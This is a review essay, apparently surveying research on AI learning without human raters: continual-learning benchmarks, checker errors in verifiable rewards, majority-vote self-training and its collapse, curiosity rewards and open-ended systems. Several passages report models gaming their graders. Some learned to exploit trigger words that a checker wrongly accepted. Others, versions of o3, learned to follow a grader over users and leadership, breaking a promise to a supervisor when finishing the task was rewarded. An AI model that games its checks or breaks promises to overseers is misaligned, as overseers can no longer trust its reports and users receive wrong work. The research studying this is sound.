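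gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

In one of the six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it doesn't use. If it needs 12 queries without experience and 6 with it, its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The maximum reward is 1, so it has gained 0.4 of a possible 0.8, or 50 per cent. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change data formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

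The other domains are software engineering, radio monitoring, disease studies, poker and sales forecasting. The best of the 12 systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the earlier text simply left in its context, had a gain of 25.4 per cent. GPT-5.4 did as follows with different kinds of memory:

| Memory | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier text left in context | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories automatically | 20.2% | $18.3 |
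| ACE playbook | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad that the model edits | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Leaving the text in context beat the playbook and the notepad, but Mem0 matched it on gain with the same model, so the results only partly support Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that it beats dedicated memory systems. On the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, Sonnet with the full text also ties on gain with the coding agent Claude Code, which runs the same model, so the ranking at the top isn't firm.

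The series contain only tens of tasks, which favours keeping everything. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) acknowledges that longer series might expose the limits of keeping everything. The researchers haven't yet tested any method that changes the model's weights.

Asawa also describes how agents misuse experience. One agent forecast sales too high, then too low, and then returned to its original forecast instead of trying a figure in between. Another had a notepad but dismissed relevant definitions as belonging to a different study.

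A low gain can also mean that the tasks had nothing useful in common. To test this, *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) measures how much earlier experience improves later results in two kinds of task series, covering coding, research and reasoning. One kind is designed so that partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks are useful in later ones, while the other doesn't guarantee any such overlap.

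The controlled series showed much more clearly than the ordinary series which memory designs helped agents learn. In the ordinary series, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made agents perform worse. How much an agent appears to learn therefore depends partly on whether the experimenters put something worth learning into the series.

### Noticing that an answer has changed

*Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced OAKS, which tests whether models update their answers as a story unfolds. A model receives a text in chunks of about 2,000 tokens and answers the same questions after each one. The correct answers change 4.7 times on average. One part has about 1,200 questions on artificial text, and the other has 870 multiple-choice questions on 39 novels.

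The 14 models averaged 39.4 per cent on the artificial text and 57.5 per cent on the novels. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on the artificial text (66.3 per cent) and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the novels (76.7 per cent). On the questions whose answers changed most often, the averages fell to 33.3 and 53.0 per cent.

Kim and colleagues examined several models more closely on the artificial text. The models switched to the new correct answer 38 per cent of the time when the answer changed, but also switched to a wrong answer 32 per cent of the time when it stayed the same.

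Dedicated memory systems didn't solve this. Using Qwen2.5-7B, a simple search for relevant passages scored 32.4 per cent on the artificial text, while the best memory system, MemAgent, scored 31.3 per cent. But MemAgent led on questions whose answers changed frequently, by 29.1 to 27.5 per cent.

OAKS measures accuracy after every chunk but doesn't measure gain separately, so it doesn't distinguish learning from general ability. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before answering raised its score on the artificial text from 42.9 to 60.3 per cent, even though the model had no new way to store what it had read.

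### What agents choose to remember

Agents that write their own notes have to judge what will be useful later. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tests this with small grid puzzles that disappear and later return with new inputs. A saved method would help when a puzzle returns, since the old answer no longer applies. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post about the results, explains the penalties, which are one unit for each wrong attempt or extra demonstration and the full 16 units for an unsolved puzzle.

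When three agents running GPT-6 Luna chose what to write in their notes, they saved almost none of the budget that learning could have saved. One of them loaded its notes nearly every time it returned, but the notes contained only general advice. When the researchers told the agents to keep one working program per puzzle, the agents saved between 17 and 62 per cent of that amount.

One agent solved 52 per cent of returning puzzles when its notes named the puzzle, and 81 per cent when they did not. The notes may have hurt its performance, or it may have written more about the puzzles it found hard.

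The people who told the agents to save programs had already decided part of what would be worth having later. More capable models may need less of this help. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an experiment in which a newer model did far better with 10 memory files than an older one with 413. The newer model had saved plans and rules it had tested, and left out anything already in view.

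The newest models are also better at learning from practice. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game, Earthborne Rangers. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, uses the first eight playthroughs for learning and counts the better score from the last two. This result is stronger than the gains in Continual Learning Bench, whose published results cover only earlier models. But it comes from a single game, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of work.

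### Who chose the tasks, the order and the score

| Test | Tasks and order | Score | What the system could choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues | Researchers chose both | Correct answers or completed actions, checked by a program | Playbook entries in ACE, practice questions in Cartridges |
| OAKS | For the novels, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed questions and paid readers corrected or rejected them. The text set the order | Agreement with the recorded answer after each chunk | What to store, in the memory systems |
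| AgentCL | Researchers built the series | Improvement from earlier tasks | Which experiences to keep, within each memory design |
| Continual Learning Bench | Researchers designed the tasks and schedules, and experts reviewed the tasks | A reward for each domain, such as queries saved or forecast accuracy | What to write down, in systems with notes |
| Continual-ARC | Researchers arranged the series of puzzles | Budget used | What to save, unless researchers specified it |
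| Epoch AI's board-game test | Epoch AI chose the game and the number of playthroughs | Result of the better scored playthrough | How to play and what to take from practice |

Agents in several of these tests chose what to keep, and Shu and colleagues' memory system filters out experiences it rates as unreliable. Some newer tests leave more to the agent. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), each task is a small machine-learning research project, and the agent forms hypotheses, runs experiments and selects its final solution within a fixed budget. But none of these systems could replace the benchmark's score with one of its own.

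Programs did most of the scoring, which counts against the supervision claim in these settings, but people had set the standards the programs applied. Two or three experts reviewed each Continual Learning Bench task for realism and for whether earlier lessons would be useful later. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) relies much more on human standards, assessing agents' work against 16,125 criteria that people wrote and checked.

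## Training experiments without human raters

The programs that score agents in a benchmark can also supply the reward while a model trains. Nobody then has to rate the model's answers, so experiments that train models this way test the supervision claim directly. Some also do without an answer key and compute the reward from the model's own answers.

### Rewards from a checking program

A program computes a verifiable reward by comparing a final answer with an answer key, running code against unit tests or checking a proof. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such rewards and their errors. They report that most open reasoning models now depend on training with verifiable rewards.

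A common training method is GRPO, short for group-relative policy optimisation, which Harrington and colleagues tried on changing facts and share prices. The checker gives each answer i in a group of answers to the same question a reward rᵢ, usually 1 or 0, and GRPO scores the answer against its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r + ε)

Aᵢ is the answer's advantage, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

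Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. For each token, it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) × A)

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds ρ between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. With δ at 0.2, a token in a good answer earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20 per cent, which keeps updates small. Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

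Scoring in these experiments is automatic, but people usually wrote the questions, the answer key and the tests. GRPO also reinforces any answer the checker accepts, even if it is wrong.

### How checkers err

Different checkers tend to make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi's review includes these examples:

| Checker | Usual mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching rules | Rejecting right answers | Accepted 86–93% of right answers in mathematics, but only 35–58% in general science |
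| Unit tests | Accepting wrong programs | Passed a wrong fix that an automated attacker had found, on 28.5% of sampled tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified |
| Language-model judges | Accepting wrong answers | One judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on the mathematics test MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones |

There are exceptions. One rule-based checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more.

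Suppose a checker accepts a fraction f₊ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction f₋ of right ones. A right answer then earns 1 − f₋ on average and a wrong one earns f₊, so the difference is

J = 1 − f₊ − f₋

If the errors are random, theory predicts that learning speed is proportional to J, so learning stops when J is 0 and goes backwards when J is negative. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent with unflipped rewards. J doesn't fully predict the result, though, because Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30 per cent.

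Errors that a model can learn to trigger do more harm than random errors, which it can't exploit because no feature of an answer predicts them. In an arithmetic experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Any answer with that word earned an above-average reward, so GRPO made the word more common in each round. The model finished with 0.6 per cent of answers right, against 85.6 per cent with an accurate checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, because the advantage was too small.

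The same thing happens with errors that nobody planted. One language-model judge tended to approve answers that opened with a phrase typical of reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94 per cent of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:".

### What a proof checker certifies

These problems can also arise with Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows but can't check whether the formal statement captures the intended problem. For example, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The statement "n − 5 is at least 0 for every n" is therefore provable, although it is false under ordinary subtraction.

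Mistakes in formal problem statements occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five sets of Lean problems that produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were true only because nothing could meet their conditions. Human judgement is therefore still needed, but to state the problem rather than to score the proof. Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving, which is part of what Cao and Yang call the verifier gap.

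### Majority votes as rewards

New problems may have no answer key, so *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote among the model's own answers instead. The model answers each question 64 times, and a program finds the most common final answer. Answers that match it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the 64 answers. The method relies on right answers tending to agree with one another more than wrong ones do.

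Suppose the model gives 16 answers. Three agree on a wrong answer, one is right, and the other 12 are wrong in 12 different ways.

| Answers | Reward from the vote | Reward from the true answer | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 that agree on a wrong answer | 1 | 0 | 2.08 | −0.26 |
| 1 right answer | 0 | 1 | −0.48 | 3.87 |
| 12 scattered wrong answers | 0 | 0 | −0.48 | −0.26 |

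Although the label is wrong, 12 of the 16 rewards are correct. *TTRL* found a similar gap in practice, with only 37 per cent of the labels but 92 per cent of the rewards correct at the start of training.

The second figure is not very reassuring, because the four incorrect rewards in the example are those given to the right answer and the most popular wrong answer. Training on this question alone would make that wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely, so any benefit has to come from other questions.

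Zuo and colleagues trained each model on a test's own questions, without the answers, and found large gains overall. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 questions from an American school mathematics competition, and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500. Its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell slightly, from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent. Training on one test also improved scores on the others, so the model wasn't just learning the answers to particular questions.

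The choice of model is a problem, however. In another study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word, which suggests that many of them were in its training data. Llama-3.1-8B could do this for only 3.8 per cent. Llama's gains from voting are therefore better evidence, though they were smaller. Its score rose from 48.6 to 63.7 per cent on MATH-500 and from 4.6 to 10.0 per cent on AIME 2024. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

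### How long the gains last

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) investigated whether these gains continue. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They compared majority voting with four rewards that measure the model's confidence in the words it generates, and tuned the main training settings for each. They tested the model on three sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each problem.

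At first, training on voted answers matched or beat training on true answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities the model gave to each token in its answer. If every probability is 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 20-token answer scores 0.12, so the model drifted towards very short answers. Two others averaged confidence over the tokens, which favoured repetition because repeated text is easy to predict. Voting failed more gradually, as did self-certainty, which rewards predictions far from treating every possible next token as equally likely.

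He et al. explain the pattern as "sharpening". If each round of training carries a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model, the best solution for that round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). In the 16-answer example, with β at 1, the popular wrong answer's share would rise from 19 per cent to 39, 63 and then 82 per cent over three rounds. Real updates move only part of the way to the best solution, but they still raise the probability of whichever answer was already most likely.

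To check this, they trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. Its preferred answer went from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, training did not change whether the answer was correct.

Sharpening can't be the whole explanation, because training on one problem can affect others. He and colleagues trained the model on six problems where the highest-scoring answer was mostly wrong, and its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. They also trained it on 32 problems where almost every vote was wrong, and its scores on two competition sets still rose.

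Collapse also depended on the number of training problems. Over 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse, but those trained on 512 or more did. This fits the results of Zuo et al., who trained on small test sets. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally.

They call collapse inevitable, which goes further than their evidence. One model that had already trained on worked examples of reasoning kept its reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match those the true answers would give, above 0.8 for the whole run. They also propose a way to choose models for further training that takes little compute: count the steps of training by voting before a model's reward accuracy falls below 1 per cent. Across seven models, this count predicted the gains from training with true answers well. They say the method needs no true answers,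 but it does, because they define reward accuracy by comparison with them. Without some true answers, a developer would see only that the reward was rising.

Other studies found similar failures. In one, the share of right answers fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent while the reward rose. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested voting on three models. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6 per cent of problems and learned to solve only 0.7 per cent, yet average accuracy stayed flat or rose. Presumably average accuracy didn't fall because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve.

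### When wrong votes cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that looking at one problem at a time misses why voting works. Each update combines the gradients from a whole batch of problems. They split the voting update into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − s) × G_true + E

G_true is the update that training on true answers would give. The shrinkage s is the share of that update lost through voting, and it acts much like a smaller training step. The misdirection E is a push at right angles to G_true, and it is the only part that changes the direction in which the model moves.

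If each wrong label pushes in its own direction, the pushes partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of the number of problems. The true-answer updates share a direction, so their total eventually grows in proportion to the number of problems. The length of E relative to G_true, written R, follows

R² = εk² × (1 + (εB − 1)a) / (1 + (B − 1)b)

B is the number of problems in the batch, ε is the fraction with wrong labels, and k is the size of a typical error relative to a typical true-answer update. The alignment between errors on different problems is a, and the alignment between true-answer updates is b. Both are 0 if the directions are unrelated. Suppose half the labels are wrong, k is 1 and b is 0.02:

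| Problems in the batch | R if errors are unrelated (a = 0) | R if errors share a direction (a = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 2,560 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A bigger batch gets rid of unrelated errors but not shared ones.

Wilson and colleagues measured these updates on five models. Voting errors were about as unrelated as those from a random reward. After correction for sampling noise, the voting and true-answer updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. In a typical batch, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answers to it. The majority answer was wrong on 76 problems in the first training batch, but the voting update still raised the expected true reward on 82 per cent of them.

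They also corrupted true labels on purpose and scored how closely the direction of the resulting update matched that of the true one, with 1 meaning the same direction. When 20 per cent of the rewards were wrong, random errors left the score at about 1, but errors produced by a rule based on answer length cut it to 0.29. With 31 per cent wrong, the length rule gave −0.13, so the update pointed slightly backwards. This may also help explain why trigger words are so harmful, since a word that works on every problem produces the same error each time.

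The result describes only single updates, and Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, reporting results up to step 20. By that step, training with voting had raised the accuracy of the model's majority answers on MATH-500 from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent, while training with true answers had raised it to 84.5 per cent. Errors from successive steps also shared a slight common direction, so they built up a little faster than they would by chance.

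The comparison leaves out the problems where the model most needs correcting, those where all its answers were wrong, because training with the true answers produces no update on them. Training with voting often does produce an update on these problems, and that update rewards a wrong answer.

So the two papers are compatible. Voting can push a model in nearly the right direction at each early step and still ruin it after hundreds of steps. How that happens is unclear. Wilson and colleagues suggest that errors may accumulate when a model sees the same problems repeatedly. But in He and colleagues' experiment, going through 32 problems 600 times did not make the model collapse, while training on larger sets, with far fewer repetitions, did.

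### A little outside checking

If wrong votes cause the collapse, correcting some of them might prevent it. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, confirmed that training stayed stable when they removed the wrong votes. They then provided true answers for only 20 per cent of problems, which a program selected.

The program estimates how much the advantages based on the vote differ from those the true answer would give. In the 16-answer example, the difference is 6.0 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 8 (exactly opposite), so a true answer would be very useful there. The program can't calculate this difference without the true answer, so two small networks predict it from features such as how the votes divide and how long the answers are. Training keeps the votes that look reliable, uses true answers where they should help most, and skips the remaining problems.

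*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used no human answers during training. Lean checks the answer that wins the vote. If the check succeeds, the answers that match get a reward of 1. If it fails, the winning answer gets a small penalty and the more common of the remaining answers get larger rewards. In the 16-answer example, this reverses the advantages from the vote. The three popular wrong answers get an advantage of about −2.08, and the other 13, including the right one, get 0.48.

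These are the average test scores. The two experiments used different tests, so their scores aren't comparable with each other.

| Outside check | Model | Votes alone | Votes plus check | True answers for every problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers for a chosen 20% | Qwen3-1.7B | 23.2 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| True answers for a chosen 20% | Qwen3-4B | 32.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| True answers for a chosen 20% | Qwen3-8B | 36.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
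| Lean | Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Lean | Llama-3.2-3B | 30.9 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Lean | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

The chosen 20 per cent closed between 55 and 88 per cent of the gap between voting and true answers. A random 20 per cent barely helped the middle model, and the other two did slightly worse than with voting alone.

The Lean results need more caution. Software must first translate each problem into Lean, which is partly why only 84.5 per cent of the answers that passed the check were right. Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the most popular answer even when the check failed. By their formula, this gives the same rewards as plain voting, yet Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.2 this way and 41.4 with plain voting. Either the runs differed in some other way or results vary a lot from run to run, so gaps of a point or two in the table may mean little.

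Even a poor check can help if it only adjusts the votes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives extra weight in the vote to answers that an outside tool approves. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25 to 39 per cent of the approved answers were right, but the method beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. Discarding every answer the tool rejected made results worse.

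Occasional checking is much less effective against errors that a model can trigger. In the experiments with trigger words, an accurate checker every tenth step made a permanent stall temporary. Preventing collapse required an accurate checker every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

A model can sometimes check its own work, because checking is easier than solving. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown puzzles, in which the solver uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. The model wrote a solution, then judged it in response to a separate prompt, and its judgement served as the reward. An instruction-trained model's score rose from just over 60 per cent to more than 80 per cent. A model without that training improved with one wording of the checking prompt but not with another.

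Most open-ended writing has no final answer to vote on or prove. For such tasks, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, gave a model a higher reward when a second model assigned a higher probability to the words of its answer. The trained models beat their starting versions in 52.5 to 71.4 per cent of comparisons judged by other language models. Nobody rated the outputs, but human standards still entered indirectly, because the reward measures resemblance to what the second model would write, and that model's developers had already trained it to follow instructions. The experiments used only small models and no long runs, so they can't show whether this reward would also collapse.

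Taken together, these experiments are strong evidence against the supervision claim in mathematics and code, because models improved greatly without anyone judging their outputs. They also show that a model's own answers are a poor replacement for outside checks in long training runs. The outside check doesn't have to be a person, but in nearly all these experiments people chose the problems. (Some self-play systems invent their own.)

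### Learning to side with the grader

A model can also learn to do whatever passes the check, rather than what its developers intend. This is hard to detect because both aims produce the same behaviour when the intended behaviour also earns the reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two aims in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their answers.

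Their method trains two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy's documents say that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and the other copy's documents say the reverse. The documents never describe how a model behaves, so the copies have no example to imitate. If each copy writes code in the style its documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's supposed preference over the users'. The researchers put these claims in training documents because a capable model might recognise a claim in its prompt as a test.

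The researchers first tried the method on models that they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but was less reliable for a model trained to please users. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. This increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Preferences between the other parties changed much less.

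In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. According to the documents, either the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

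| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version looks very honest in the last column only because it believed that honesty earned the reward. The versions had no safety training and the researchers had planted the beliefs, so these rates don't describe a released product. A second honesty test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

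Training that rewards cheating on tests strengthens a model's tendency to follow the grader's supposed preference. Højmark and colleagues compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that another group had trained to cheat. Switching the supposed preference changed the original model's coding style by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86. In Kimi K2.5, another model, the shift grew only from 2 to 15 points.

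This also bears on the origin claim. OpenAI's staff chose what to reward, but presumably nobody chose "follow the grader even when our leadership wants something else" as a goal. Training seems to have produced that priority. The experiment is only weak evidence of a goal that no person chose, because it can't show whether the model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. It is better evidence that people still have work to do when scoring is automatic. More scores from the same grader wouldn't have exposed the problem, and the researchers found it only by testing cases where the grader's preferences conflicted with the developers'.

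## Experiments with systems that choose their own goals

In the experiments on o3, training seems to have produced a priority that nobody chose, but only as a side effect. Other researchers have tried to build systems that find their own goals, which tests the origin claim more directly. Each system still needs something that favors some goals over others, and people may have supplied it.

### Three formulas for curiosity

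Intrinsic motivation is a built-in reward for novelty, surprise or learning progress, with no outside task. A curious agent often has a model that predicts what it will observe next. Let e be the model's error, the distance between its prediction and what the agent then observes. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent for the error itself:

r = e_before

The agent then seeks out whatever it can't yet predict. In another paper that year, Schmidhuber rewarded learning progress, which is how far the error falls once the model has trained on the new observation:

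r = e_before − e_after

A reward for novelty can work without predictions, by counting how often the agent has been in the same situation:

r = 1/√N

Count-based exploration rewards a system for each visit to a place by one divided by the square root of the number of visits, so the fourth visit earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Video-game screens rarely repeat exactly, so a plain count would treat nearly every screen as new. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) addresses this with a "pseudo-count", based on a model of how probable each screen is. If seeing a screen once raises its estimated probability from 0.010 to 0.011, the pseudo-count is about 10 and the reward about 0.32.

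Designers often multiply an exploration reward by a weight β and add it to the task's own reward, as *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) describes. When they set β, they decide how much exploration is worth. They also choose what the model has to predict, how to measure its errors and when two situations count as similar.

### Playing without a score

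Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested how well agents perform when driven by curiosity alone. They trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and rewarded them only for prediction error. The researchers used the game score only to check how well the agents played, and never gave it to the agents. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it reveals a lot about the aim. In Breakout, for example, an agent can reach a high score if it is rewarded just for each moment it stays alive.

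The best curious agents outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In a longer run on Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels. Two curious agents playing Pong against each other rallied for so long that they broke the game's emulator. Agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start, which they could already predict.

Results depended heavily on what the agents had to predict. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. The best agents predicted features that a network had learned by guessing which action led from one screen to the next. These features tend to capture what the agent can affect and leave out the rest. The designers who chose them made a judgement about what matters, though a very general one.

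Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents succeed partly because designers lay out games so that players who make progress keep seeing new things. In a few games, where exploring had little to do with scoring, curious agents did worse than random play. So even though the reward didn't include the score, the choice of environments brought in human ideas about what makes a good game.

### The noisy television

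An agent rewarded for prediction errors can get stuck watching a television that shows random static, because no model can predict the next picture and so the reward never runs out. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel. The agent took far longer to learn the way to the goal with the television there, though it eventually succeeded in some runs.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, measured the damage on a grid of 900 cells. In one half, each cell always showed the same black-and-white pattern of 200 pixels, while in the other half, each cell showed a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the model's average error on the half it could learn. Guessing grey for every pixel would give an error of 7.07.

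| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Novelty, from visit counts | 5.59 |
| Learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.74 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error did no better than guessing grey. Learning progress should make static unattractive, because practice doesn't reduce the error there. But the change after a single update is an unreliable measure, and this agent finished behind random movement. (Random movement is a strong rival here, since the grid has no obstacles.)

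Bhaskara and Wang's method trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much error will remain once the model has learned all it can. The agent's reward is the current error minus that estimate. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71 per cent of its time in the learnable half of the grid, compared with 43 per cent for an agent moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang have tested the method only on this grid.

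An agent that avoids noise can still learn things that aren't worth learning. If it is rewarded for learning progress, it could spend years memorising a telephone directory. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, call curiosity rewards an "approximate, synthetic version" of intrinsic motivation, because people also choose or change tasks so that they enjoy them more.

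These agents are a partial exception to the origin claim. Nobody chose long Pong rallies as a goal, but a person did choose prediction error as what the agents would pursue, and the rallies were a means to it.

### Reward functions found by search

A designer can also let a program search for the reward. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto set out this method in a 2009 paper, *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They defined a fitness measure F for a simulated animal, then looked for the reward that would lead to the highest fitness:

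r* = the reward r that maximises the average of F(h)

Here h is the history of an animal's whole life spent learning from the reward r. The program tries many candidate rewards, lets simulated animals live and learn with each, and keeps the best one.

In one simulated world, fitness depended only on not being hungry, but the animal couldn't eat while thirsty, so the best reward also favoured not being thirsty. In another world, food was in boxes, but only during the second half of each life. The best reward favoured opening boxes from the start, when they were all empty. This would have looked like play to an onlooker, but it meant the animal already knew how to open boxes when food arrived.

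A reward that nobody designed would weaken the origin claim, and this experiment comes close to providing one. Singh, Lewis and Barto didn't decide that opening boxes was good. The program's search gave the animal that immediate goal because opening boxes led to food. But they supplied the reason for the goal by choosing the fitness measure, and they also chose the features from which the program could build a reward.

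Later work has extended the search from rewards to learning rules. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind let a network generate the targets towards which agents adjusted their behaviour and predictions, without specifying what the predictions should mean. The researchers tuned the network to increase the total reward of a population of agents playing 57 Atari games. The resulting rule beat all existing rules on those games and did well on tests that played no part in the search. The rewards came from the games' own scores, so human game designers had again decided what counted as success.

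The best reward for training a system can also differ from the measure used to score it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had programs write rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot, then scored the robot on the height of its torso. Using torso height itself as the reward gave a score of 0.348. The best machine-written rewards had a median score of 0.372 and nearly always taught the robot to jump, whereas rewards from a rival system often left it standing tall. The programs came up with the rewards that led to jumping, but the researchers had chosen height as the measure of success.

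### Machines that collect concepts and obstacle courses

Open-ended learning is meant to keep producing new and useful behaviour or artefacts without a fixed end goal. An early attempt was Douglas Lenat's mathematics program AM, from the 1970s. It started with about a hundred basic concepts, such as sets, and about 250 rules of thumb for creating new concepts and rating how interesting they were. It kept a list of possible tasks and worked on whichever had the highest rating.

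One of the rules was to look at extreme cases. Once AM had the idea of divisors, this rule led it to numbers with very few of them, the primes. AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

AM's ratings determined which concepts it developed, but Lenat had written the rules behind those ratings and picked out the discoveries worth reporting. His rules suited sets and simple arithmetic. They became less helpful as AM moved further from these subjects, and it ran out of interesting things to do.

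Newer systems generate environments for a learner to practise in. POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, pairs simulated two-legged walkers with obstacle courses. It repeatedly alters the courses, for instance by widening gaps or raising stumps. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it favours courses unlike earlier ones. Walkers can also transfer between courses. POET's walkers mastered some courses that were too hard for walkers trained on them from scratch.

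*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, which generates levels for two-player games and keeps those where the learner's regret is high. Regret is the gap between the learner's result on a level and the best possible result. It is therefore zero both on impossible levels and on levels the learner has mastered. As training went on, laser-tag levels gained more walls and racing tracks gained more sharp turns.

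In both systems, a program decides which environments to keep, but people wrote the test it uses and decided what kinds of environment it could build. POET would produce only obstacle courses, however long it ran.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

A task can be new and suitably difficult but still dull. An agent that has learned to collect five pieces of wood can make progress by learning to collect six, then seven. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang and three colleagues introduced in 2023, is designed to filter out such tasks. It measures which tasks the agent is making progress on, then gives a language model a list of what the agent can already do and uses the model to predict which other tasks would be interesting. Agents trained this way learned more than agents trained on tasks chosen by learning progress alone.

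OMNI, short for "Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness", uses a language model to select which tasks are worth keeping. Its designers use a language model because it has learned human ideas of what is interesting from human writing. The model is meant to apply those human standards without people having to judge each task.

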